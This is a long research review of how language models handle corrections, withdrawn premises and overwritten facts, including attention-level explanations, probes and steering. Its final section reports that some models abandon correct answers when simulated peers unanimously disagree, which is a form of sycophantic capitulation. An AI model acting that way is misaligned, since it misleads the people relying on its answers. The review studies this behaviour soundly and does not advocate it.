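Early experiments on language models added information rather than withdrawing it. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, based a test called Belief-R on an experiment the psychologist Ruth Byrne did with people in 1989. The model reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late there. It then reads a third premise, either that she will study late there if the library stays open or that she will if she has textbooks to read.

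The premise about opening hours suggests that the library might close, so the expected answer changes to "she may or may not study late." The premise about textbooks only adds another reason to study, so the conclusion should stand. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models on 1,744 such questions and found that models generally struggled to revise their conclusions appropriately. Models that were better at changing their conclusion often did worse on questions where it should stay the same. The same trade-off later appeared when users withdrew premises.

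Belief-R has a weakness as a test of correction because the model is never told that anything was wrong. The original conclusion still follows logically from the first two premises, regardless of the third premise about the library's opening hours. A model that keeps that conclusion is reading the premises literally, unlike most people in Byrne's experiment, but it is not making a logical error.

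*ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, 2025) comes closer to real corrections by removing or adding facts and rules over several turns of a conversation. It reports that models often fail to stay logically consistent as the facts change. But Park, Lim and Choi point out that *ReviseQA* removes premises only when the answer should change, so it would never penalize a model for always abandoning its conclusion after a removal.

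*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, April 2026), a small study, found the opposite failure. It took problems from FOLIO and ProofWriter, changed one premise in each, and asked the question again. The edit could add support for the conclusion, add a fact that defeats it, remove its support, or add something irrelevant. Qwen3 1.7B answered 66.7 percent of the original questions correctly and 46.7 percent of the edited ones. When it had been right at first and the answer should have changed, it kept the old answer 60 percent of the time. It made no errors when an edit added support, but failed every time an edit removed the support or defeated the conclusion. Qwen3 4B also kept its old answer 60 percent of the time when it should have changed. Neither model changed an answer because of an irrelevant edit.

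The smallest model in the study, Qwen3 0.6B, answered "Uncertain" to every edited question. This made it look good at giving up conclusions that had lost their support, because "Uncertain" was the correct answer in those cases. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini did much better than the Qwen models, scoring 95 percent before the edit and 85 percent after. Each model was tested on only 20 or 30 problems, so these percentages are rough.

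Both studies tested Qwen3 4B, which helps explain why they seem to disagree. On ProofWriter, Dhanda found that the model never gave the right answer after a conclusion lost its support, and Park, Lim and Choi found that it did so in only 15.4 percent of cases. Yet on their candidate task, it was always right when the answer should have changed and usually wrong when the answer should have stayed the same. A model can therefore abandon answers too readily in one task and not readily enough in another, so no single test will reveal a general tendency.

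### Recalculating after a correction

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) used a stricter measure. It introduced BeliefTrack, a set of puzzles in which the model has to list every explanation that still fits the evidence. In one type, a hidden rule decides whether three numbers get a "yes" or a "no". In the other, the model works out which fault in an electrical circuit would explain the instrument readings. A program checks the list after each turn.

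Suppose three rules are possible: the numbers are in ascending order, their sum is greater than 10, or the largest and smallest differ by no more than 5. The numbers 4, 5, 6 get a "yes", which fits all three rules. Then 3, 8, 1 get a "no", which eliminates the sum rule because 3 + 8 + 1 = 12. The user then corrects the second result to "yes". The model now has to restore the sum rule and eliminate the other two, since 3, 8, 1 are not in ascending order and the largest and smallest differ by 7. Apologizing or simply deleting the last step is not enough to make this update.

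Xu and colleagues counted three kinds of failure separately: changing the list when the new evidence was redundant, getting it wrong after a correction, and changing it because of irrelevant remarks. Qwen3.5 9B failed 60.0 percent of the corrections in the rule puzzles and 62.7 percent in the circuit puzzles. The older Qwen2.5 7B failed 98 percent in both. These rates overstate how often a user would see a failure, because the researchers ran each puzzle three times and counted a failure if any run went wrong. If the runs were independent, a failure rate of about 26 percent per run would produce 60 percent on this measure.

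Corrections also became harder to apply when more turns separated them from the mistake, whereas delay had made no difference to the readers of the warehouse story. When Xu and colleagues stopped the conversation and asked a model to rank all the possible rules, a rule that the correction should have restored often stayed near the bottom. In other cases the model ranked the right rule first but still left it out of its list.

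Instructions again did little to fix the problem. Xu and colleagues told the models to track the valid evidence and to restore eliminated possibilities after a correction. For Qwen3.5 9B, these instructions raised the failure rate after corrections from 60.0 to 69.0 percent in the rule puzzles and barely changed it in the circuit puzzles.

They then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. The reward was the number of explanations that appeared in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appeared in either. For example, if the correct list contains only the rule about the sum and the model lists that rule and one other, the reward is ½. Training Qwen3.5 9B on the rule puzzles reduced its failures after corrections to 8.0 percent. Unlike most of the finetuning gains on the candidate task, much of this improvement carried over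 to puzzles the model had not practiced, with failures on the circuit puzzles falling from 62.7 to 21.4 percent. Scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge barely changed.

It is too early to credit reinforcement learning with the difference. The two types of puzzle look different, but both require comparing a list of possibilities with the evidence so far. The step from choosing candidates to logic problems is larger. BeliefTrack also provides little evidence about how stronger models handle corrections. Xu and colleagues found error rates of 20 percent or more in a pilot with GPT-5.2 and two other large models, but that pilot tested irrelevant remarks rather than corrections.

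### Being told to disregard something

In all these experiments, the researchers asked about the conclusion directly after changing the evidence. None of them gave a model a story, withdrew the cause of an event, and counted how often the withdrawn cause appeared in later inferences, as Johnson and Seifert did with people. Like the human research, studies that tell a model to disregard part of its prompt include a comparison condition in which the information never appears.

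Companies often use one language model to judge the work of another. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rate texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts said that the text was a revision and that the earlier rating had been low. The researchers had picked this earlier rating at random, but mentioning it still lowered the average ratings of seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

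They then tested GPT-4.1 with a warning to disregard earlier scores, which ended with the sentence "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment." On the one summary they tested, the earlier score lowered the rating by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 points with it. With the warning, it no longer made much difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, but including the block of information about earlier attempts still lowered the rating.

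The same warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted commercial messages into three categories. For 219 messages, the researchers supplied a wrong label as the earlier judgment. Without the warning, seeing this label lowered accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4 percent whether or not the model saw the label. An older system had actually misclassified another 222 messages. On these, seeing the old label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 10.4 percentage points without the warning and by 7.2 points with it.

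Comparing each prompt with its own runs without the earlier judgment gives a rough estimate of remaining reliance, the share of a claim's effect that survives a correction. The warning left about 107 percent of the effect on the summary, 70 percent on the misclassified messages and none on the other messages. The last figure is uncertain because the true change in accuracy with the warning could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 5 points. Still, the same warning to the same model did not reduce the effect on one task and apparently removed it on another. The warning also differs from a correction because it described the earlier judgment as irrelevant, not false.

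*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether LLM judges could tell when an answer cited a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. Given only descriptions of both documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of 24 outdated citations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 17. When the prompt also contained a record that wrongly listed the old standard as still in force, Gemini caught 1, and GPT-5.5 and Claude each caught 9.

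When told that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements, these three models recovered most of the catches they had lost, but they also resumed raising false alarms about standards that were still valid. The warning may have worked because it explained what could be wrong with the record, or because these models are more capable than GPT-4.1. The two studies differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. Either way, the models could reach the right answer from the documents they were given, without relying on the record.

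### Corrections that are themselves wrong

A model can also follow an instruction to correct something but get the correction wrong. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models math problems along with plausible but false equations, as a confused student might. They looked at problems that each model could solve without the false equations. In some runs, they instructed the model at the start of the conversation to correct any misinformation.

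Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, tried to correct the equations in 51.5 percent of cases with this instruction, up from 2.25 percent without it. But wrong or incomplete corrections rose from 1.0 to 47.75 percent, so nearly all the additional attempts failed. The model's final answers also became less accurate.

GPT-4o mini, a much stronger model, attempted a correction in 9.25 percent of cases without the instruction and in 94.25 percent with it. Its accuracy rose only from 85.6 to 88.2 percent, about a fifth of the way to the 98.0 percent it reached without the false equations. The instruction itself caused part of the remaining loss, since it lowered accuracy to 96.1 percent on problems without misinformation.

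Feng and colleagues found that corrections also helped less the later they came. They inserted an accurate correction to a false equation at different points in the reasoning of three Llama models. A correction at the first step roughly doubled the accuracy of the 11-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, a correction after the first tenth of the steps could be worse than none. By then the model had probably already used the false equation in several calculations, and the correction did not fix those.

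Based on this result, the researchers finetuned GPT-4o mini on 1,054 examples with a correct correction in the first step. Finetuning and the instruction together raised the model's accuracy on problems with false equations to 95.7 percent, almost exactly its accuracy without the false equations. The model attempted a correction in every case, and about 80 percent of its corrections were right.

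## Experiments that replace an old fact while it stays in view

The simplest way to make a claim out of date is to give the same thing a new value. If a meeting moves from Lyon to Geneva, a model asked for the city only needs to pick the later one. The model doesn't have to work out any logic, so a wrong answer is easier to interpret than in the puzzles. Experimenters often replace the value many times, so every value except the last is an old claim, or *old value*.

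Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, built a large version of this overwriting task. They prompted the model to act as a secretary and follow a stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque", "tools: plunger" and "visual art: Pollock". At the end, the model had to give the latest value in each category. The stream mixed entries from 46 categories, with between 3 and 400 values per category.

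Every model did worse as values accumulated. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values, so it dropped about as much from 10 values to 100 as from 3 to 30. Larger models declined more slowly. Wang and Sun tested models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finishing in May 2025.

To test whether longer prompts alone caused the decline, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and changed how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but its accuracy was below 5 percent when it had to report all 46. Prompt length can't explain this difference, though reporting 46 values also requires a longer answer.

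Telling the models to forget all previous updates to a category raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 values, and many errors then came from the entries just before that instruction. When another prompt asked the models to state where the answer would be, they correctly replied that it was at the end of the stream, but were no more accurate afterwards. As with the Lyon ticket, correctly stating which information counted did not lead the model to use it.

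Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which a user asks for the current values and the assistant answers, followed by a new message with the remaining updates. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 values as it had at 30 to 45 without it. But the break also reduces the influence of everything before it, including information that is still correct.

### First values and latest values

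Psychologists distinguish *proactive interference*, in which old information disrupts memory for new information, from *retroactive interference*, in which new information disrupts memory for old. In comparable experiments with people, retroactive interference is usually stronger. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) compared the two in 39 language models. They used streams like those of Wang and Sun, but for each stream they asked for the first value in each category in some prompts and the latest in others.

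With three values per category, the models averaged about 94 percent accuracy in recalling both the first value and the latest. With 300, they still gave the first value correctly 24.6 percent of the time, but the latest only 3 percent. All 39 models did worse overall on the latest value. Chattaraj and Raj scored each model's accuracy across all stream lengths, with a maximum of about 188. Scores for the first value averaged 69.5 points higher than scores for the latest, a gap of 1.73 standard deviations.

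The gap varied greatly between models. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest values, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 and 22.0. If accuracy changes linearly between the tested lengths, a model scores 22.0 by answering perfectly at three values per category and getting nothing right at ten or more. That score needs caution because such a sudden collapse looks more like a failure to return usable answers than growing confusion between values. The models returned no value in 42.5 percent of all errors on latest values and an earlier value from the right category in 56.1 percent.

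### What the wrong answers contain

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, studied these wrong answers in more detail and tried to trace them to particular computations inside the model. They first tested Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on lists in which a variable changed value among unrelated lines. In 80-line lists, the model gave the current value 70 percent of the time when the variable had two earlier values and 38 percent of the time when it had eight. It made no errors on matching lists where the variable never changed.

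Across all these lists, the model gave 333 wrong answers. Of these, 331 were old values of the right variable, and the other two were values from elsewhere in the list.

Stronger models handled more changes. With 64 old values, GPT-4o and two open models with 70 billion parameters or more returned an old value in 7 to 16 of 50 prompts each. In a harder test, Guo and colleagues wrote long dialogues with 256 old values. GPT-4o returned an old value in 32 of 36 dialogues, even when allowed to write a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at length before answering, got all 36 right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34 right. These dialogues asked for one value rather than 46, but they are good evidence that simple overwriting is no longer a serious problem for strong reasoning models.

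The studies disagree about which old value models return when they answer wrongly. When Qwen2.5 7B had to choose among two old values and the current one, all 54 of its wrong answers were the more recent old value. Chattaraj and Raj found that when there were few values, wrong answers tended to come from the start of the stream. No simple rule, such as a preference for whatever the model read first, fits both results.

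Multiple-choice questions can hide the problem. On an existing test of changing preferences, Qwen2.5 7B was right about 70 percent of the time whether it wrote its own answer or chose from a list. But old preferences made up 82.1 percent of its errors when it wrote the answer and only 29.4 percent when it chose one. (GPT-4o classified many of the written answers, so the first figure is approximate.)

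### Long logs and practical decisions

Guo and colleagues also found a task that much stronger models failed. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations that move parcels or software files between 16 slots. They told the models to ignore operations that failed or ran only in a test environment, and to name the item in one slot without running any code.

GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 logs right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 18. In nine of its failures, Opus reached the output limit before giving an answer. When Guo and colleagues replaced each log with a snapshot of every slot's final contents, both models answered all 40 questions correctly.

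This task differs from replacing Lyon with Geneva because each operation depends on where earlier ones left the items. In one log, Opus traced an item backwards correctly through 210 moves, then made a calculation error, picking the wrong slot from a rotation of four. All 13 of Opus's completed wrong answers named an item that had once been in the slot, but after so many moves among only 16 slots, nearly every item would have been there at some point.

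Related models did well on practical decisions. In 24 scenarios, each model had to choose the best option after the requirements for a set of bookings or a schedule were revised by a user or in a log. The history contained up to 96 instructions. Some applied to all projects, some overrode these for a single project, and some withdrew an earlier instruction. Each model answered four versions of each scenario with the full history. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the best option in 95 of its 96 answers, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 92 each, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 88. The remaining answers were badly formatted, cut off or lost to service failures, and none was a readable choice of a worse option.

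These scenarios are a better test of correction than the logs. If the user withdraws a project's own budget, the shared budget applies again, so the model has to recover an earlier conclusion instead of just taking the latest number. The small models in the retraction experiments often failed at this kind of step. The twenty-four constructed scenarios show that a long history of changes need not lead to bad decisions, but they can't show how often the stronger models would fail in ordinary use.

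### Mentioning the old value again

People often repeat an old claim while correcting it, as in "it's not in Lyon any more". To test how such mentions affect language models, Guo and colleagues wrote 1,200 dialogues about preferences in music, meals and ways of learning. In one, a user prefers visual learning and then switches to reading. Shortly before the question, the user adds that visual "was an earlier choice for my learning style, and is no longer current." Qwen2.5 7B still answered "visual", while GPT-4o answered "Reading".

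In the first version of the dialogues, the user later said that they were "still thinking about" the old value, which a reader could take as a change of mind. Qwen returned the old value in 84.8 percent of those dialogues. When the user instead clearly described the old value as an earlier choice, the figure fell to 25.5 percent, so the ambiguous wording explains much of the first result.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether the position of the mention matters. They kept the messages the same and moved only the mention that clearly presented the old fact as past, placing it either 20–32 or 2–8 messages before the question. Moving it closer raised Qwen's rate of old answers from 14.8 to 36.7 percent, while GPT-4o gave no old answers in either position. In a second set of dialogues on more varied subjects, the rate rose from 21.7 to 27.8 percent for Qwen but did not rise for Llama 3.1 8B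 or GPT-4o. Repeating an old claim near the question can therefore make some models, but not all, return to it.

### From the hidden state to the answer

When Qwen answers "visual", the new preference may have disappeared from its hidden states, or it may still be there without determining the answer. Guo and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish these two cases. Its input was the last layer's hidden state just before the answer, and it assigned a probability to each of 21 possible preferences. They tested the probe only on dialogues that were not in its training data.

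When the model returned an old value, the probe could still recover the current one. It gave the current value an average probability of 84.8 percent in Qwen2.5 7B and 82.2 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. These probabilities were about 7 percentage points lower than when the model answered correctly, after adjusting for the length of the dialogue. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave the current value 3.2 to 6.4 percent.

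The next step was to look at *attention*, the mechanism by which a model takes information from earlier text. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head computes a *query* at the current position and a *key* at every earlier position, and scores how well they match. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix the information from those positions. Guo and colleagues added up the weights on mentions of old values (*A*<sub>old</sub>) and on the current value (*A*<sub>current</sub>), and calculated the old-value share:

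ρ<sub>old</sub> = *A*<sub>old</sub> / (*A*<sub>old</sub> + *A*<sub>current</sub>).

In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model returned an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was only 1.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Adding a conflicting value shifted attention toward the old one in all five models where the comparison was reliable, even when they answered correctly. This shift, which Guo and colleagues call *attention drift*, therefore can't fully explain the errors.

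To find out which computations mattered, they took 120 lists that Qwen got wrong and made matching versions that it got right. The matching lists had the same values in the same places, but the earlier entries belonged to other variables, so they no longer competed. The researchers then copied one part of the computation from the successful run into the failed one. If *g* is the model's score for the current value minus its score for the old value, the recovery is

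*R* = 100 × (*g*<sub>replaced</sub> − *g*<sub>failed</sub>) / (*g*<sub>successful</sub> − *g*<sub>failed</sub>).

A recovery of 100 means that the replacement restored the whole difference between the two runs. Replacing hidden states in the late layers gave a recovery of 78.1, while replacing them in the early and middle layers gave about zero. Replacing the keys of the old values gave 49.2, but replacing the key of the current value made the result worse (−21.3). So in Qwen, much of the error comes from how strongly the old entries match the query, and the late layers determine the answer.

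To search more finely, Guo and colleagues used Pythia-160M, which has about one fiftieth as many parameters as the smallest model above. Removing the heads that favored old values corrected 38.4 percent of its errors on new examples, compared with 8.7 percent for randomly chosen heads. Repairing the key of the updated value fixed 92.8 percent of errors when the question came immediately after the update, but only 8.7 percent when the rest of the conversation, which mentioned the old value again, came first. In 82 of 121 error cases, the model favored the current value at first and switched to the old one only after reading further text.

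In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) found a similar change over time in eight larger models. When a user changed a detail of a request, all eight initially depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models no longer showed this difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention. So a model that uses a correction in its next reply may stop using it later in the conversation.

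### How old values can outweigh the current one

Guo and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical explanation. They assume a single-layer model that copies one of the listed values, each with probability equal to its attention weight.

Suppose a user has moved a meeting from Lyon to Basel, then to Bern, and finally to Geneva. With invented numbers, the attention weights might be 0.30 for Geneva, 0.20 for Bern, 0.15 for Basel and 0.10 for Lyon, with the remaining 0.25 spread over other words. Geneva has the largest single weight, but the three old cities add up to 0.45. When this simplified model outputs one of the four cities, the probability that it is an outdated one is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 percent.

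Each further change of city adds another old city that the model could pick instead of the current one. Even if Geneva keeps five times the weight of each old city, the model picks it 62.5 percent of the time against three old cities but only 20 percent of the time against twenty.

Recency doesn't guarantee a higher weight either. If *s*<sub>c</sub> and *s*<sub>o</sub> are the attention scores of the current value and one old value, and *T* is a constant that controls how sharply the weights differ, then

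*P*(current) / *P*(old) = exp((*s*<sub>c</sub> − *s*<sub>o</sub>) / *T*).

Many models encode position by rotating the queries and keys, which makes part of the attention score rise and fall with distance like a wave. Guo and colleagues give an example with *T* = 1 and a single wave, so that the score at distance *d* is cos(2π*d*/10). A current value at distance 1 then gets about six times as much attention as an old one at distance 5. After five more positions of text, the distances are 6 and 10, and the old value gets about six times as much attention as the current one. Real heads combine many such waves with the content of the text, so the example shows only that the architecture allows this reversal.

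One weakness of this explanation is that in most of these experiments the model always gave its most probable answer instead of sampling from its probabilities. In the example above, that answer would still be Geneva, because the three old cities are separate answers, each less probable than Geneva. For the model to answer wrongly, a single old value has to be more probable than the current one. Measurements from one attention head in Pythia-160M suggest that this does happen. When the model failed, the highest-scoring old value had a slightly higher score than the current one on average, and the old values together had 60 percent of the attention weight.

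### Redirecting attention

If attention to old values causes the errors, shifting that attention to the current value should fix them. In selected heads, Guo and colleagues added a number β to the attention scores for the current value and subtracted β from those for the old values. This multiplies the ratio of the current value's weight to the old values' weight by *e*<sup>2β</sup>. In the meeting example, β = 1 raises this ratio from 0.67 to about 4.9, and Geneva's share of the weight from 40 to 83 percent.

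The table shows the percentage of correct answers on dialogues that the researchers had not used to choose the heads. They adjusted β to each dialogue for the first five models and kept it fixed for the last two. The last column shows the results when they did not change attention and instead wrote the current value into the conversation before the question.

| Model | Unchanged | Attention redirected | Written reminder |
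|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6 | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 |

Redirecting attention preserved at least 98 percent of the answers that were already right, and applying the same method to random positions had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that attention can control the answer in most of these models. The method is less impressive as a repair, because a program first has to find the current value by matching the fixed phrases in these dialogues, and a program that can do that could answer the question itself. The written reminder also worked better in four of the seven models. It often failed in the two Llama models, even though it put the right answer just before the question.

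Other repairs don't need a program that already has the answer. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) trained a small extra network to estimate which entries are outdated and reduce attention to them. With this network, the model gave the current value 97.0 percent of the time after ten updates, while other methods stayed below 18 percent. The test used only a transformer with 793,000 parameters. Dokme and Heck built a controller that uses the model's hidden states to identify which details a search should include, then takes their values from the user's latest explicit statements. On average over five models, it raised the share of fully correct search queries from 31.8 to 62.1 percent.

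### Whether a readable value is a used value

Guo and colleagues describe what their probe measures as recoverable information, "not a belief state", so the probe results don't establish that the model knew the answer and failed to say it. The researchers also steered the hidden states toward the current value and produced many more correct answers, but they had to supply the correct value to choose the direction. Pushing a model toward an answer at the last layer can make it give that answer regardless of what caused the original error.

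Information can be readable inside a model without being used. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that in very small models, a probe could read the right answer almost perfectly, but the output came from the wrong place in up to 87 percent of the cases where this error could be detected.

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tested steering without supplying the right answer. They gave models a list of nouns paired with actions, added random text and asked for one of the pairs. Whenever their probe read a different answer from the one the model gave, they steered the model toward the probe's answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models they steered, by an average of 16.8 percentage points, although 3 to 36 percent of the answers that had been right became wrong, depending on the model. The pairs never changed in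 that test, but when a later instruction replaced one, the probe's accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell close to the level of guessing. So in these small models, the current value often could not be read after an update, at least with this kind of probe.

Dokme and Heck found mixed results in conversations where a user asks for something like a hotel or a restaurant and the assistant has to search a database. After the user changed a detail, a probe could read the old value where the user had first mentioned it (87 to 90 percent accuracy) and the new value where the user had introduced it (89 to 94 percent). But just before the model wrote its search, a probe for which of two competing values was current was only 51 to 59 percent accurate, little better than chance. Some of the larger models chose the right value much more often than this probe did, so they probably held the information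 in a form that the probe could not read.

The difference from the 85 percent in Qwen may come from the task. Guo and colleagues took their measurement just after the model had read a direct question about one preference. In the database task, the model had not yet begun to write about the relevant detail. It may work out which value is current only when it needs that value. If so, a probe reading taken after a direct question is weak evidence of what the model would do in a neutral task such as booking a train.

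Blocking a model's access to old mentions provides the best evidence that they cause errors in more natural conversations. In searches where a model had used an outdated value, Dokme and Heck blocked it from attending to the outdated mention. This corrected 17 of 28 errors (61 percent) in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 47 of 121 (39 percent) in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Blocking random or unrelated text corrected only 7 to 11 percent. The old mention was therefore responsible for a good part of these errors, though most of the Llama model's errors remained after the block and may have had another cause.

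Nobody can run these tests on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8 without access to their internals. The causal evidence comes from much smaller open models, and the most detailed part comes from Pythia-160M. The stronger models also make different mistakes, such as losing track in a log of 2,048 operations, and there is no good reason to assume attention drift causes those.

### Choosing the wrong value and rejecting the new one

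If a user moves a meeting from Lyon to Geneva and the model still answers "Lyon", it may have retrieved the wrong line from its context. It may also have registered the correction but not adopted it, perhaps because a calendar entry still lists Lyon. Both failures produce the same answer but need different remedies. A reminder or a less cluttered context may help with the first, while fixing the second depends on how much weight the model gives the source of the correction.

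Most of the errors in this section are failures to choose the right value. In one version of the preference dialogues, the model had to name the value the user had set in their most recent explicit update. A model that doubted the update could still answer correctly, because the question was about what the user had said, but Qwen2.5 7B often answered wrongly. Errors also became more common with more old values and with a nearer mention of one, neither of which makes the update less believable.

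After an update, the dialogues include a scripted assistant reply such as "Your choice has been saved", which the model reads as its own earlier message. A final answer that uses the old value therefore contradicts an acknowledgment already in the conversation. However, the tested model didn't write that acknowledgment, and the scripted reply never names the new value, so these experiments can't show how often a model confirms a new value in its own words and then uses the old one.

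A model can also leave the corrected detail out altogether. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a model that fails to recognize that it should supply one of the listed values and one that supplies the wrong one. Dokme and Heck made a similar distinction for 687 details that their Qwen model had omitted from its searches. In 230 cases, the hidden state gave little sign that the model was treating the detail as relevant. In 197, the detail registered as relevant and the model did not prefer a wrong value, but it still left the detail out of the search. The model clearly preferred a competing value in only 38 cases, and the remaining 222 were ambiguous. When the researchers wrote the name of the missing detail into the search, the model filled in the correct value in 93.4 percent of the 197 cases, but in 13.2 percent of the 38.

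None of these experiments gave a model good reason to doubt the new value. The users were describing their own preferences and plans, and the logs included a statement of which operations counted. To test whether a model accepts a correction, an experiment would have to vary the correction's credibility while keeping the number and position of the old values the same.

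## Admissions of error and the hidden states behind them

In the overwriting experiments, the outdated value came from a user or a log. Models also have to correct their own claims, and they admit errors in two ways. In an *unprompted admission*, the model identifies its mistake before anyone objects. A *concession* follows a user's objection, and it may itself be a mistake, since users also object to correct answers.

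### Admissions that nobody asked for

Yuqing Yang and Robin Jia studied unprompted admissions in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* They needed wrong answers that a model could recognize as wrong, because a model that lacks the relevant fact has nothing to admit. They asked models to name a person with a certain profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City, or to name a celebrity given the celebrity's lesser-known parent. Models often get both kinds of question wrong.

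If a model answered the question about New York with "Hillary Clinton", for example, the researchers asked it in a separate conversation where Clinton was born and what her profession is. If the replies conflicted with the requirements of the original question, they kept the answer for the experiment. They then put the answer after the question, as if the model had just written it, and let the model continue. A larger model judged whether the continuation acknowledged the error.

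The models seldom took back these wrong answers. On the birthplace questions, Llama 3.1 8B took back 25.8 percent of them, OLMo 2 7B 13.2 percent and Qwen2.5 7B 11.2 percent. On the celebrity questions, the figures were 14.8, 1.5 and 2.9 percent. When the models did take an answer back, they were usually right to do so. All three are small models from 2024, and Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models, which often write things like "Wait, no" but also go over alternatives needlessly. The low rates therefore can't be assumed to hold for systems that reason at length before they answer.

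Models fail to admit some errors partly because they stop writing too soon. Llama ended its reply directly after the name in 74.1 percent of the birthplace examples. Adding the word "is", which made the model continue the sentence, raised the share of wrong answers it took back from 25.8 to 57.4 percent. The extra word made no real difference on the celebrity questions, so stopping early can't fully explain the missing admissions.

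### How a model judges the answer it has just given

A model that doesn't acknowledge an error may still represent the answer as wrong internally, or may represent it as correct at that moment. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained a probe to detect whether a short answer to a trivia or science question is correct, using the hidden state just after the answer. They trained it on 2,400 questions from other collections, half of them paired with wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo.

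When applied to the models' own answers, the probe was better at predicting whether a model would retract an answer than whether the answer was right. This fits the explanation that a model fails to retract a wrong answer because it treats the answer as correct. After the wrong answer "Hillary Clinton", the hidden state often resembled the state after a correct answer, even though the same model could give her birthplace when asked. Ordinary uncertainty about the answer was a much weaker predictor of retraction.

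The researchers then tested whether this internal judgment affects what the model writes. In each layer they averaged the hidden states after correct answers (*h*<sup>+</sup>) and after wrong ones (*h*<sup>−</sup>) and took the difference, *v* = *h*<sup>+</sup> − *h*<sup>−</sup>. They steered the model at a single point, the last piece of the answer:

*h*′ = *h* ± α*v*,

where α sets the strength. Subtracting *v* made the models take back more than 70 percent of all answers. Adding it cut the rate to nearly zero.

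However, steering a model toward doubt does not make it better at finding its mistakes. About half of the Llama answers tested were wrong. In the runs with the added "is", steering made Llama take back 97.2 percent of the wrong birthplace answers, but only 50.3 percent of the answers it took back were wrong. Llama was therefore taking back nearly all its answers, including the correct ones. The direction controls whether the model takes back an answer, regardless of the reason for doing so.

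Yang and Jia tested how the doubt affects the rest of the reply by copying parts of the computation from steered runs into unsteered ones. On the birthplace questions, copying how strongly the model attended to the answer raised the rate of admitted errors only from 57.4 to 59.4 percent. Copying the *value vectors*, which carry information from the answer to later words, raised it to 97.8 percent. So the doubt works mostly by changing the information that later words get from the answer.

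Training can improve the judgment itself. The researchers finetuned Llama to state after each answer whether it was correct. The model then rejected 84.5 percent of the wrong answers on birthplace questions, though only 78.2 percent of its rejections were justified, down from 90.1 percent. The original probe also tracked correctness more closely after this training, which suggests that the model had learned more than the wording of the statements.

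Only one experiment in the study bears on whether an admission changes the work that follows. When the researchers steered Llama toward doubt just after it had made a mistake partway through a math problem, it went on to reach the right answer in 20 percent of cases. The other 80 percent may include problems where it never withdrew the faulty step, so the figure is only a rough indication of how often doubt leads to a correction.

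### Giving way to other people

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found that four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters gave up correct answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones. The models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then saw answers from six simulated peers. They abandoned 62.9 percent of their correct answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and corrected 51.5 percent of their wrong answers when all six were right.

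In the comparison group, where peers disagreed, the rates of harmful and helpful changes were 15.6 and 32.7 percent. Unanimous wrong peers therefore added 47.3 percentage points and unanimous right peers only 18.8, which is the basis for the title. But three of the disagreeing peers gave the correct answer, while the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the correct answer had the most support. That kept harmful changes low and helpful ones high in the comparison group, which exaggerates the difference between the two increases. Qu and colleagues also note that questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder, and that the peers never gave reasons for their answers.

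Individual models varied widely around the average. When their peers were unanimous, Qwen2.5 7B gave up 95.5 percent of its correct answers and fixed 98.2 percent of its wrong ones, while Gemma 2 9B gave up 18.4 percent and fixed 5.0 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced harmful changes only when all the peers were wrong, and asking them to reflect afterwards made them less likely to change their answers at all.

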